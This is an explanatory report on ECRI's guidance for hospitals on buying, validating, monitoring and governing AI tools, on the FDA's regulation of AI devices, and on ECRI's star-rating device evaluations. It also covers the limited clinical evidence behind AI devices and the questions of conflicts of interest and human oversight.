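# ECRI's guidance, device evaluations and governance advice on AI in hospitals

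## What ECRI is, and why hospitals need advice on AI

ECRI is an independent American nonprofit that tests medical devices, collects reports of device failures and advises hospitals on safety. In recent years it has extended that work to artificial intelligence in patient care, advising hospitals on how to choose, test and monitor AI tools. The work led to a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. News of the contract came in late 2026.

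Joel Nobel, a physician, founded ECRI in 1968 as the Emergency Care Research Institute. ECRI traces its founding to the death of a four-year-old boy after a hospital defibrillator malfunctioned. ECRI's *About Us* page dates the death to 1963, during Nobel's internship, while its *In Memoriam of Joel J. Nobel, MD* (2014) dates it to 1968, when he was a resident surgeon. In 1971 ECRI published its first evaluation of medical equipment based on independent laboratory testing, and it still runs a testing laboratory.

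Acquisitions have since widened ECRI's scope. In 2020 it bought the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which works to prevent medication errors, and in 2024 it bought the Just Culture Company, which works on workplace culture in healthcare. ECRI and ISMP together run a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a federally certified body to which US healthcare providers can confidentially report safety events. The PSO has gathered more than 8 million reports. ECRI also runs the Problem Reporting Network, a separate channel for reporting problems with devices and technology. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has designated ECRI an Evidence-based Practice Center, one of the institutions that review medical research for the government.

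### Who pays for ECRI's work

Almost all of ECRI's money comes from fees. ECRI's *Form 990* for 2022, the tax return that American nonprofits must make public, reports revenue of $75.2 million. Memberships, publications and related research brought in $54.3 million (72%). Technical assistance, which includes consulting, accident investigation and evidence reports, brought in another $20.3 million. Contributions came to $15,000. The pattern has held since. ProPublica's *Emergency Care Research Institute* page, which compiles the organization's filings, lists revenue of $80.4 million for 2024, with 97% from program services and none from contributions. ECRI spent $2.8 million more than it took in that year, its third deficit in a row.

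It is hard to tell how much of this is public money. ECRI left the line for government grants blank in 2022, but its technical assistance clients include federal and state agencies, and it does not separate their fees from those of hospitals. ECRI also sells to the companies whose products it judges. Its highest-paid staff included a senior account executive for manufacturers in 2022 and one for government in 2023. It is not clear from the job title what manufacturers buy, but these sales are why ECRI's conflict-of-interest rules matter to anyone who relies on its star ratings of devices.

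ECRI earns its income from advice, so it has a financial incentive to warn hospitals that they need advice on AI, as it often does. The case for that need should therefore rest on evidence from others, and it largely does.

### What FDA clearance shows

An AI-enabled medical device is a product that uses AI for a medical purpose and that the FDA regulates as a device, typically software such as a program that flags suspected strokes on scans. Nearly all reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If there is no such device, the maker can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show safety and effectiveness without that comparison. Premarket approval is the most demanding route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices from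 1995 to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

The value of showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one depends on how well the older one was tested. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in their *PLOS Digital Health* review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, that many of the older devices never had rigorous clinical validation. A new device can therefore have the same gap in its evidence, as can later devices that are compared with it.

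Most makers do test their software, by running it on stored scans or records for which the right answer is already known. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 68.6% of the devices had this kind of retrospective analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial, and 22.8% had no clinical testing because their makers relied on similarity to an earlier device. The documents also often lack detail. Of the 691 devices in the benefit-risk study, 368 had a reported study design, which was a randomized trial for six of them, and only 31 had any information on the demographics of the test population.

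When a hospital buys a cleared device, it knows that the FDA found the device comparable to one already on sale and, usually, that the device performed acceptably on archived cases. The hospital still doesn't know whether patients fare better when doctors use the device, or whether the device would be as accurate on the hospital's own patients.

### Software that escapes device regulation

Some hospital AI never goes through clearance. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or suggestions about a patient, and under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 part of it is not a device in law. ECRI aimed its best-known criticism of the FDA's policy here at a 2022 version, which the agency has since replaced. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29, 2026. Software falls outside device regulation if it meets all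 four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

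The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. It cites automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. An alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or stroke therefore still counts as a device, even if it draws only on the patient's record. Any decision support meant for patients also counts as a device.

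The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. Such a product would ordinarily fail the third condition. The FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning that it will not enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency gives pairs of examples to mark the edge:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates the software as a device |
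|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |
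| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

Critics of the 2022 version had wanted looser guidance. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that they included the current chairman of the Senate health committee and argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the agency issued it without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

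The four conditions concern the data that go into the software and the way it presents its advice. None of them sets a standard of accuracy. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies in plain language, so that clinicians can judge whether the test patients resemble their own. But this guidance is not binding, and the agency does not review how well non-device products perform before they go on sale, so the hospital has to check performance itself.

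### Local validation, drift and planned updates

Local validation means testing an AI tool on a hospital's own patients, equipment and workflow before relying on it. The standard example of why this is worthwhile is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts which inpatients have or will develop sepsis. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, in use it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. A hospital could measure these rates on its own wards by running the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, then comparing the alerts with doctors' eventual diagnoses.

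Performance drift is a change, usually a decline, in a tool's accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change. For example, a hospital might validate a stroke-detection tool and then replace its CT scanners a year later. If the new scanners produce images with a slightly different texture, the tool may begin to miss small bleeds that it used to catch. The software is unchanged and nothing has visibly broken, so the hospital will notice the problem only if it is still tracking the tool's accuracy.

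The software can change too. Makers of AI devices may agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which lets them update a model within set limits without a new submission each time. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each might bring. This is sensible, since a model that nobody can retrain will become outdated, but the version a hospital validated in March may not be the version running in September. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* warns that device performance "may be unexpectedly altered" even under such a plan, and that hospitals need ways to deal with the new risks.

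### How thin the evidence is

In a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized up to December 5, 2025. They could link 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had an evaluation of outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology, with 1,059 of the devices, accounted for three of the trials.

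Even the 34 trials provide limited evidence. Industry sponsored 32 of them, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit as their main measure. Twenty-five enrolled no more than 500 people, and only nine reported results for any subgroup.

These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials through registry links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries and outcome studies through an automated literature search, so they could easily have missed a university trial that began after clearance. But the search method can hardly explain so large a shortfall, since ten times as many trials would still leave about three-quarters of the devices without one. The researchers acknowledge that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices through channels that are not public, but they object that hospitals cannot see that evidence.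 They also do not expect companies to fill the gap unprompted, because investors reward clearance and insurers cover cleared devices with or without proof of benefit.

Recalls are a rough measure of what goes wrong after AI devices are authorized. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024 and found 182 recall events across 60 of them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

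This finding is easy to overstate. About 94% of the devices had no recall, and because trials are rare across the whole field, most recalled devices would probably lack them anyway. A recall may also mean a software fix and no injury. However, the study may have missed some problems, because the researchers had little follow-up time for devices cleared after 2022 and could not count faults that makers repaired in updates without calling them recalls. The timing of the recalls is more telling, because a trial before launch, or a careful local test, has some chance of catching problems that surface within months.

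### Which hospitals use AI, and which check it

Most American hospitals already use some AI. In 2024, 71% had predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. This software scores a patient's risk or forecasts an event. The figure understates total AI use because it excludes the image-reading products that make up most of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The underlying survey closed in September 2024.

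Adoption of predictive AI varies widely among hospitals. Among those in a multi-hospital system, 86% used it, against 37% of independent ones. The share was 96% in large hospitals and 59% in small ones, and 81% in cities and 56% in rural areas. It was 44% in government-owned hospitals and 50% in critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. Use also differed greatly by records vendor, with 90% of the market leader's customers using predictive AI, against 50% of other hospitals. Four in five hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their records vendor, which suggests that it often arrives as a feature of a system the hospital already owns rather than as a purchase somebody had to justify.

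Of hospitals using predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they evaluated it for bias, and 79% said they monitored it after launch. Fewer said they evaluated all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. The survey was answered by whoever knew each hospital's technology best and did not test how good the checks were, and about half of the hospitals surveyed did not respond. Two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI named a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. Radiology Business' *‘Insufficient governance of AI’ is the No. 2 patient safety threat* (2025) cites a separate 2023 survey in which only about 16% of hospital executives had a systemwide policy on AI use and data access. The surveys were done in different years and asked different questions, but a hospital can have a committee to evaluate AI before it has rules for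 the committee to apply.

Hospitals that lag in adopting AI are also less likely to evaluate their models locally for accuracy and bias. ONC found this at small, rural and independent hospitals, and at hospitals that were not customers of the market leader.

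## ECRI's advice on buying, testing and governing AI tools

ECRI's main statement on AI in hospitals is a position paper, apparently from June 2024, that includes a seven-point plan for using AI safely. According to ECRI's *Harnessing AI for Better Health*, the paper answers six questions: how healthcare uses AI now, what the risks are and how to manage them, what assurance regulatory clearance should provide, how to assess what an AI tool can do, how to monitor its performance, and how organizations should proceed. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI calls on hospitals in the paper to define the outcome they expect, assess the risk in the setting where staff will use the tool, and monitor performance afterwards.

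ECRI's *AI in Healthcare Applications and the Potential for Preventable Harm* makes seven recommendations. Hospitals should set up an AI governance committee, define their goals, validate the tool's performance, insist on transparency from suppliers, prepare their data, monitor the tool over time, and report adverse events. Most of these steps would be sensible for any expensive equipment, but they are harder with AI because a tool's accuracy depends on the hospital's patients and can change after purchase.

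### Before purchase

ECRI advises hospitals to start with the problem they want to solve. In a February 2025 ECRI webcast on AI risks, Jillian Hillman, an engineering manager at ECRI, warned that a model poorly matched to the problem will disappoint, and that a hospital with no measures of success cannot tell whether the tool is working. "Better sepsis care" is too vague to measure, but a hospital could check a target such as giving antibiotics an hour sooner.

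Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, gave similar advice in November 2026 at HLTH, a health technology conference in Las Vegas. A purchasing committee should ask whether the device solves a problem that staff have and whether it fits their working conditions. As Health Data Management points out, a surgeon can explain what a new system might make possible, but the anesthesiologist knows how much room is needed around the patient. Vicki Lewis, who manages ECRI's work on human factors engineering (designing equipment and tasks around how people really behave), recommends thorough usability tests before purchase, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

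The committee should then look at the data behind the tool. Francisco Rodriguez-Campos, who evaluates imaging technology for ECRI, said in a webinar covered by Healthcare Dive that a model's training population should match the hospital's patient population. So that hospitals can check this, Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose what is in their products on something like a nutrition label. "There can't be any black boxes," he said. Judging by ECRI's other advice, the label should include the size, diversity and sources of the training data, a clear explanation of how the tool works, and its performance under ideal conditions.

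A label like this would help a hospital rule out unsuitable products, but the supplier would write it, and a device is likely to perform better under ideal conditions than on a busy ward. So Schabacker also advises buyers to find out which other hospitals use the device, consider whether those hospitals are comparable to their own, and seek an independent assessment where possible.

Jim Martucci, an ECRI consultant, suggested in the webcast that hospitals decide how much scrutiny a tool needs by considering how serious the patient's condition is and how much the tool's output matters to care. Software that diagnoses strokes would rank high on both. Martucci also asked whether anyone can explain how the model works, because if no one can, the hospital relies on the tool entirely. ECRI does not exempt administrative software from scrutiny, because even a scheduling tool can affect patient care.

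### Before use

Rodriguez-Campos judges an AI tool by whether it works better than the process it replaces. Many tools make an existing task faster or more accurate, so a hospital needs to record how well it does that task before turning the tool on. Hospitals can easily neglect this baseline, which is hard to reconstruct later, especially if nobody was recording the relevant times or errors.

ECRI also recommends that independent bodies validate the tool on real-world data. ECRI sells independent evaluations, so it stands to benefit from this advice, but there is good reason to test locally.

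Suppose a sepsis tool flags 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The supplier tested it at a hospital where 50 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis, but at the hospital that wants to buy it, only 20 in every 1,000 do.

| Per 1,000 patients (hypothetical) | Supplier's test hospital | Buyer's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 20 |
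| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 14% |

The alert has the advertised sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but staff must check about seven patients to find one with sepsis at the buyer's hospital, and between three and four at the test hospital. The buyer's staff may start to ignore the alerts. The buyer could calculate this difference before signing a contract, as long as the supplier discloses how common sepsis was in its test. But the buyer needs a local test to find out whether sensitivity and specificity will be as high among its own patients, who may be older or reach the hospital at a different stage of illness.

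### In use

The webcast panel advised hospitals to monitor the tool once it is running by tracking accuracy, turnaround time, uptime, cost savings or whatever else matches their reasons for buying it. The panel also advised them to look for hallucinations (false or misleading output that the AI presents with confidence) and to ask users whether the tool meets their needs.

Some of these measures are harder to collect than others. Uptime and turnaround time come straight from computer logs, and a survey can measure satisfaction. But to measure how many sepsis cases an alert misses, somebody has to find the sepsis patients it didn't flag. A hospital that tracks only the easy measures might not notice that a fast, reliable and popular tool has become less accurate.

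ECRI also wants hospitals to record adverse events and near misses. These records will probably be incomplete, because staff may not realize that AI played a part in an event. ECRI reports that 7% of the webcast's attendees said they knew of a case at their facility in which AI could have contributed to actual or potential harm. The poll covered only people interested enough in AI risk to attend, and it cannot be used to estimate a rate of harm per hospital or per patient.

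Hospitals also need to settle who can stop a tool that goes wrong. "Who has the authority?" Schabacker asked at HLTH, and said that health systems should answer this before they introduce the tool. Health Data Management divides the question into three decisions:

- **Override:** who can reject the tool's output immediately, for the patient in front of them?
- **Suspension:** who can stop a whole unit from using it?
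- **Restoration:** who decides that it is safe to switch back on?

The bedside clinician is the obvious person to override a single alert. Suspending the tool is harder, because a nurse who notices a run of strange alerts at night may lack the authority to turn them off, and the manager who has it may be unavailable. The hospital also needs a way to do the work while the tool is suspended. Before restoring it, someone should have evidence that the fault is gone, which could mean repeating part of the local validation. The hospital can use drills to test these arrangements.

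### Fourteen recommendations on diagnostic AI

ECRI's most detailed recent advice concerns AI that helps with diagnosis, its top patient safety concern for 2026. American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* lists 14 recommendations in four groups:

- **Workforce:** assess how the tool will fit into clinical work, encourage staff to raise concerns and investigate them, and measure staff satisfaction.
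- **Leadership and governance:** set policies and responsibilities, require staff to document AI use and its effect on diagnosis, weigh the tool's value against its cost and risks, assess its usability, and train staff to use it.
- **Learning:** tell clinicians to use their own judgment and seek second opinions on AI diagnoses, train them to report errors, track disparities between groups of patients, and teach critical thinking, with regular skill assessments.
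- **Patients and caregivers:** disclose the use of AI, obtain informed consent, let patients opt out, and address their concerns.

These recommendations mainly concern the people involved with the tool. They do not explicitly include testing diagnostic accuracy on a hospital's own patients, so hospitals should read them together with ECRI's earlier advice on validation.

Consent may be the hardest of them to carry out. A hospital can ask a patient before a doctor enters the patient's details into a chatbot. It is much less clear how a patient would opt out of a risk score that the records system calculates automatically for everyone on the ward, or whether opting out would make their care safer.

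### The governance committee and ECRI's paid help

ECRI gives most of this work to an AI governance committee, which approves tools, sets the measures of success and reviews performance. The committee should include administrators, clinicians, IT specialists and others who understand the work the tool will affect. Schluth says its job is to confirm that each tool fits the organization's ethical principles and improves patient outcomes without causing harm. In its 2026 advice, ECRI also recommends that these committees define the hospital's policies for assessing and introducing AI tools, HIT Consultant reports.

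Legal risk is another reason to assign responsibilities clearly. At a 2025 conference for hospital risk managers, Scott Lucas, who heads ECRI's device safety work, helped lead a workshop with a mock deposition about fictitious accidents. According to 24x7 Magazine, the scenarios included AI-based patient monitoring and ambient scribing, in which software drafts clinical notes from a conversation. In a real case, a hospital would be in a better position if it could show who approved the tool and what they checked.

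ECRI has used a weak statistic to argue that hospitals lack such governance. *Ensuring Safe AI Use in Healthcare* (ECRI, 2025) cites the 16% figure for systemwide AI policies from 2023. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) traces what appears to be the same figure to five of 31 respondents. Such a small sample is poor evidence about American hospitals in general, and ONC's later, much larger survey is a better guide.

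Hospitals can pay for help from ECRI's *Patient Safety Advisory Services*, which offers consulting on healthcare technology, including incident investigations, safety strategies and medical device management, as well as human factors engineering. ECRI gives no prices there and lists no separate service for AI governance, although its AI specialists include consultants. It describes its guidance as "unbiased, vendor-free", but it also sells to manufacturers, which buyers should consider when judging that claim.

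ECRI's free online AI hub includes the position paper, articles on ethics and risk management, and material that only members could read before. ECRI opened it up in response to an "unmet need" across the industry, according to 24x7 Magazine's *ECRI launches free AI resource hub*. Other guidance is still available only to members.

### Is a clinician's glance a real check?

ECRI's advice relies heavily on human oversight. In its report on technology hazards for 2025, quoted by MedTech Dive, ECRI wrote that AI has great potential value "only if human decision-making remains at the core of the care process". The webcast panel also considered it essential that clinicians check AI results and guard against complacency.

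Schabacker is less confident that such checks work. At HLTH, he gave the example of a clinician reviewing an X-ray with the help of AI. A hospital can require the clinician to look at the image, but a brief glance doesn't prove that the clinician would catch a serious error.

Arithmetic supports his doubt. If an AI tool reads 98% of X-rays correctly, a clinician who approves every reading without looking will also be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy would hardly distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful one. The hospital would have to count how many of the tool's roughly 20 errors per 1,000 X-rays the reviewer corrected. It could find the errors by comparing a sample of readings with later tests or a second expert's opinion.

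A better tool makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because errors become rare and the reviewer pays less attention. Christie Bergerson, another ECRI specialist, said in the webcast that performance "can drop dramatically" when clinicians rely on AI too much, and that a bad pairing of human and AI can be worse than either alone. ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2026* (2026) also warns that unchecked dependence on AI can erode critical thinking. If so, reviewers may get worse at catching errors the longer a hospital relies on them to do it.

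Schabacker's doubt is compatible with ECRI's insistence on oversight, as long as hospitals test the reviewer's performance as well as the software's. ECRI's 14 recommendations do not call for this. Four of them concern training, and the closest they come is to propose regular skill assessments. These could show that a clinician reads X-rays well in an exam, but not whether the same clinician catches the AI's mistakes at the end of a long shift.

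### The Joint Commission's alternative

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Much of this overlaps with ECRI's advice, but there are practical differences.

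| | ECRI | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | A dedicated governance committee | A formal structure, which need not be a separate team, with regular updates to the hospital's board |
| Validation | Independent bodies should test the tool | Hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested it and whether they will validate it on a representative sample |
| Monitoring | Continuous tracking | More frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions, periodic checks for administrative ones |
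| Patient consent | Informed consent and an opt-out for diagnostic AI | Notice "when appropriate" and consent where relevant |
| Data contracts | Data should meet privacy and governance policies | Contracts should limit data use, ban re-identification of patients and allow audits of suppliers |

The Joint Commission and CHAI are more specific than ECRI about contracts and more flexible about staffing. They also recommend CHAI's Applied Model Card, on which a supplier can list a tool's known risks, biases and limitations. The card already exists and could serve much of the purpose of Schabacker's nutrition label. ECRI asks more of hospitals on independent testing and patient consent.

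The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with playbooks containing examples and recommended baseline controls, and then with a voluntary certification program based on the playbooks. Certification could give hospitals a stronger incentive than advice alone, particularly because it would come from their accreditor. But the guidance covers how hospitals deploy AI and is not meant to validate the tools, so certification would cover a hospital's procedures, and a certified hospital could still have an inaccurate sepsis alert.

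### Can small hospitals afford it?

The full program would be a heavy burden for a small hospital because it requires clinicians' time, technical staff, usability assessments and perhaps an outside evaluator. Rural hospitals commonly run at a loss and face federal funding cuts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*.

The Joint Commission and CHAI make more allowance for this. They advise hospitals to use their existing quality and safety teams where possible, and accept that the supplier may do some of the monitoring, for example through a dashboard in the records system. This saves money, but it means the company that sold the tool helps judge it. A hospital that relies on the supplier's monitoring should at least check a sample of the results itself.

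A small hospital would have trouble finding enough cases even if it could easily afford the testing. Suppose the buyer in the sepsis example tests the alert on 1,000 patients without showing staff the results. It can estimate the false alert rate quite precisely, because 980 of those patients do not have sepsis. But only 20 do, and if the alert catches 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. To measure sensitivity to within about five percentage points, the hospital would need nearly 250 patients with sepsis, or more than 12,000 patients in total.

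Small hospitals could pool their local test results with other hospitals that use the same tool. This would help most where the hospitals have similar patients and equipment, because local tests are meant to show how a tool performs under local conditions.

Some of ECRI's advice costs little beyond staff time. A small hospital can define the problem, ask the supplier which patients the tool was tested on, record a baseline, count false alerts and decide who may turn the tool off. If it cannot afford everything, it should start with these steps and apply them first to the tools that most directly affect treatment.

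### Do hospitals follow the advice, and does it work?

There is no good evidence on how many hospitals have adopted ECRI's recommendations or whether patients at those hospitals fare better, and ECRI's AI hub gives no figures on either. ONC's survey shows that many hospitals evaluate their AI, but not whose advice they follow. A hospital could easily have adopted the same practices on the advice of the Joint Commission, its records vendor or its own staff.

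ECRI gave an award to a rural health system that used AI-enhanced video to detect when patients at risk of falling were getting out of bed, and reports that safety improved immediately. This supports the tool, but ECRI does not claim that its guidance on AI was responsible. ECRI also promises a "measurable reduction in preventable harm" from its advisory services, but gives no figure for their effect on AI-related harm.

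A fair test would compare similar hospitals that introduced the same tool with and without ECRI's program, and measure how quickly each noticed a fall in accuracy and how many patients were harmed. Until someone runs one, the case for the advice rests on its reasoning. That reasoning is strong for baselines and local validation, which give a hospital facts it cannot get from the supplier. It is weaker for committees and training, because a hospital can have both without changing what staff do on the ward.

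## How ECRI evaluates AI-enabled devices

A hospital that cannot compare AI products itself can look up ECRI's device evaluations. These combine laboratory tests with clinical evidence, and ECRI uses them to rate products from one to five stars. ECRI evaluates AI products the same way as other equipment, with some added questions.

### From test design to published rating

ECRI's *Advantages of Working with the Device Evaluation Program* sets out the process for manufacturers:

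1. ECRI's specialists choose a type of product, guided by industry developments and members' questions.
2. A project engineer defines the scope of the study and drafts the test criteria. ECRI invites comments from every manufacturer with a relevant product and from outside experts, usually clinicians who use such devices.
3. Manufacturers lend their products free of charge, including any servers the software needs. They also train ECRI's staff as they would train a new user.
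4. Engineers apply the same method to every product, usually in ECRI's laboratory. They discuss major deficiencies with the manufacturer and retest if necessary.
5. ECRI weighs each product's advantages and disadvantages, taking account of the available clinical evidence, and assigns a rating.
6. Outside reviewers and the manufacturer comment on a draft, including the rating. The manufacturer can ask for a meeting, and ECRI discusses any significant changes with it before publication.

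For AI-enabled devices, ECRI also considers bias, privacy, security, whether anyone can explain the output, and unintended consequences such as hallucinations, according to *AI/ML in Healthcare* (Elugunti and Rodriguez-Campos, 2025). Its main question is whether the AI works better than the process it replaces, and it tells hospitals to ask the same thing.

AI is harder to test in a laboratory than most equipment. An engineer can measure a ventilator's airflow with instruments, but testing stroke-detection software requires scans from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so the result depends partly on whose scans the engineer uses.

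### What the stars mean

ECRI's star ratings range from one, a poor choice that most facilities would find unsatisfactory, to five, an excellent choice for most. For about four decades before adopting the stars, ECRI rated products as Preferred, Acceptable or Not Recommended. When it introduced the stars, its vice president James Keller explained that ECRI now rarely found a device that "just plain works badly". That may be less true of AI, since few AI products have been through clinical trials.

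ECRI sets its rating criteria with a particular use in mind, so a hospital with a different use might rank the same products differently. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a comparison of AI products that look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Compared with radiologists' reports, the products produced from 10 to more than 2,000 additional false positives. The researchers recommended a product with few false positives for sending patients straight to a CT scan, but one that misses few cancers for deciding which X-rays radiologists should read first. A single star rating could not rank the products for both uses, so buyers should read ECRI's criteria before its ratings.

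### Clinical evidence assessments

ECRI also publishes clinical evidence assessments, which review published studies without laboratory testing. TechNation reports that the method is based on GRADE, a widely used system for judging how much confidence to place in medical evidence. ECRI's researchers assess each study's risk of bias and rate the evidence as a whole. They also consider the technology's cost, the infrastructure it needs and its likely effect on health disparities.

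| | Device evaluation | Clinical evidence assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | ECRI's own tests, plus published studies | Published studies |
| Result | One to five stars | A rating of the evidence |
| Most useful for | Choosing between rival products | Deciding whether a technology helps patients |
| Main weakness for AI | Covers the version ECRI tested | Depends on studies that are often missing |

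An earlier version of the evidence rating had five verdicts: unfavorable, raises concerns, inconclusive, favors, and greatly favors. According to 24x7's *ECRI Institute Unveils Evidence Bar*, ECRI distinguished its approach from that of raters who give inconclusive evidence a low score. This matters for AI because a product that nobody has studied properly may still work. "Inconclusive" would often be the right verdict for AI devices, because few have been tested in published trials and 62% of the studies that Abulibdeh and colleagues found were observational.

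ECRI has opened two of its evidence analyses on AI to non-members. In one, on histopathology (the study of tissue under a microscope), ECRI concludes that AI review of digitized slides shows specificity and diagnostic accuracy relative to manual review for several cancers, including gastric, breast and prostate cancer. This is encouraging, but ECRI's short summary gives no figures and does not mention sensitivity, which a laboratory worried about missed cancers would need to know first.

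ECRI is more guarded about software for outpatient scheduling. It concludes that AI "may appear to predict" how patients will behave and how long appointments will last, and may make scheduling more efficient. On that evidence, a clinic could justify a trial tracking missed appointments and waiting times, but it should not count on savings.

### Which AI products ECRI has assessed

ECRI says it has assessed AI products for:

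- medical imaging
- fall prevention
- anesthesia
- managing chronic disease with wearable devices
- diagnosing cardiovascular disease
- colonoscopy
- behavioral therapy

The list covers the effectiveness of these products and the clinical evidence about them. ECRI does not say which products it tested in the laboratory and which it assessed only from published studies, so a listed product may not have a star rating.

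ECRI has published fuller results on fall-prevention cameras, but these are watched by people rather than AI. A staff member monitors several patients on live video and can speak to them or alert a nurse. ECRI's *Five Key Takeaways on Video-Based Patient Monitoring for Preventing Falls* summarizes an assessment of nine studies. Seven compared hospitals before and after they introduced video monitoring, and two were surveys.

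The before-and-after studies consistently found fewer falls and fewer injuries from falls. In one, the rate dropped from 2.6 falls per 1,000 patient-days to zero, and ECRI reports savings of $78,000 on fall costs and $10,000 on staffing. In another report, 81% of nurses believed remote monitoring helped prevent falls.

ECRI cautions that these results may be biased and need confirmation. For instance, a hospital might install cameras after an unusually bad few months, and falls would then probably decline anyway. A short study can also mislead, because at the old rate a full 20-bed ward, with about 600 patient-days a month, would average 1.6 falls a month and have none in about one month in five by chance. Six months without a fall would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 10,000.

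The assessment mentions AI only to note that automated systems for predicting falls had recently emerged. Those systems may not do as well as a person watching a screen, who can tell a patient reaching for water from one climbing out of bed and can speak to the patient. ECRI's *Striking the Right Balance* warns that software that uses health records to calculate a patient's risk of falling can overwhelm staff with alarms. It can also give dangerously wrong scores when staff enter data late, and may be biased if nobody has calibrated it to local patients. These warnings draw on ECRI's consulting work, and ECRI gives no error rates.

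### Claims that manufacturers have not substantiated

Manufacturers often advertise AI as an improvement to an existing device. According to ECRI, they claim, among other things, that it improves workflow, alarm management and disease detection, and lowers radiation doses. In *State of Artificial Intelligence*, a webcast about ECRI's recent device tests, staff discussed examples of AI in devices, ways it was helping patients, and "enhancement claims that are not substantiated". The webcast is undated but probably took place before May 2025, because ECRI lists Rodriguez-Campos in a more junior post than the one Rodriguez-Campos held by then.

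In its public description of the webcast, ECRI does not name any products or specify which claims lacked support. An unsubstantiated claim might still be true, so it makes sense to ask the manufacturer for its evidence. If a company says its AI allows a lower radiation dose, a hospital could ask whether radiologists found the same abnormalities at both doses. Clean-looking images would not be enough evidence, because ECRI has warned that AI reconstruction can distort scans in ways that hide or mimic disease.

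### Manufacturers' part in the process

Manufacturers can influence an evaluation at several points, since they comment on the criteria, supply the product, train the testers and see the draft. Their involvement is useful because they may notice that ECRI has set up a device incorrectly. But they have an incentive to contest only the results that are unfairly low, so their corrections could push ratings upward. The training they give testers may also be better than what a nurse on a night shift gets from a busy colleague.

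ECRI has some protection against this. It doesn't charge manufacturers to take part, and outside experts review the criteria and the draft. A manufacturer also can't easily stop a bad review by withdrawing. ECRI says it would most likely finish the evaluation using the results it already had or units from another source. If a manufacturer declines to take part, ECRI may rent or buy the product, or test one at a hospital. Getting products in these ways more often, even when manufacturers are willing to lend them, would show whether loaned products perform better than the ones hospitals receive.

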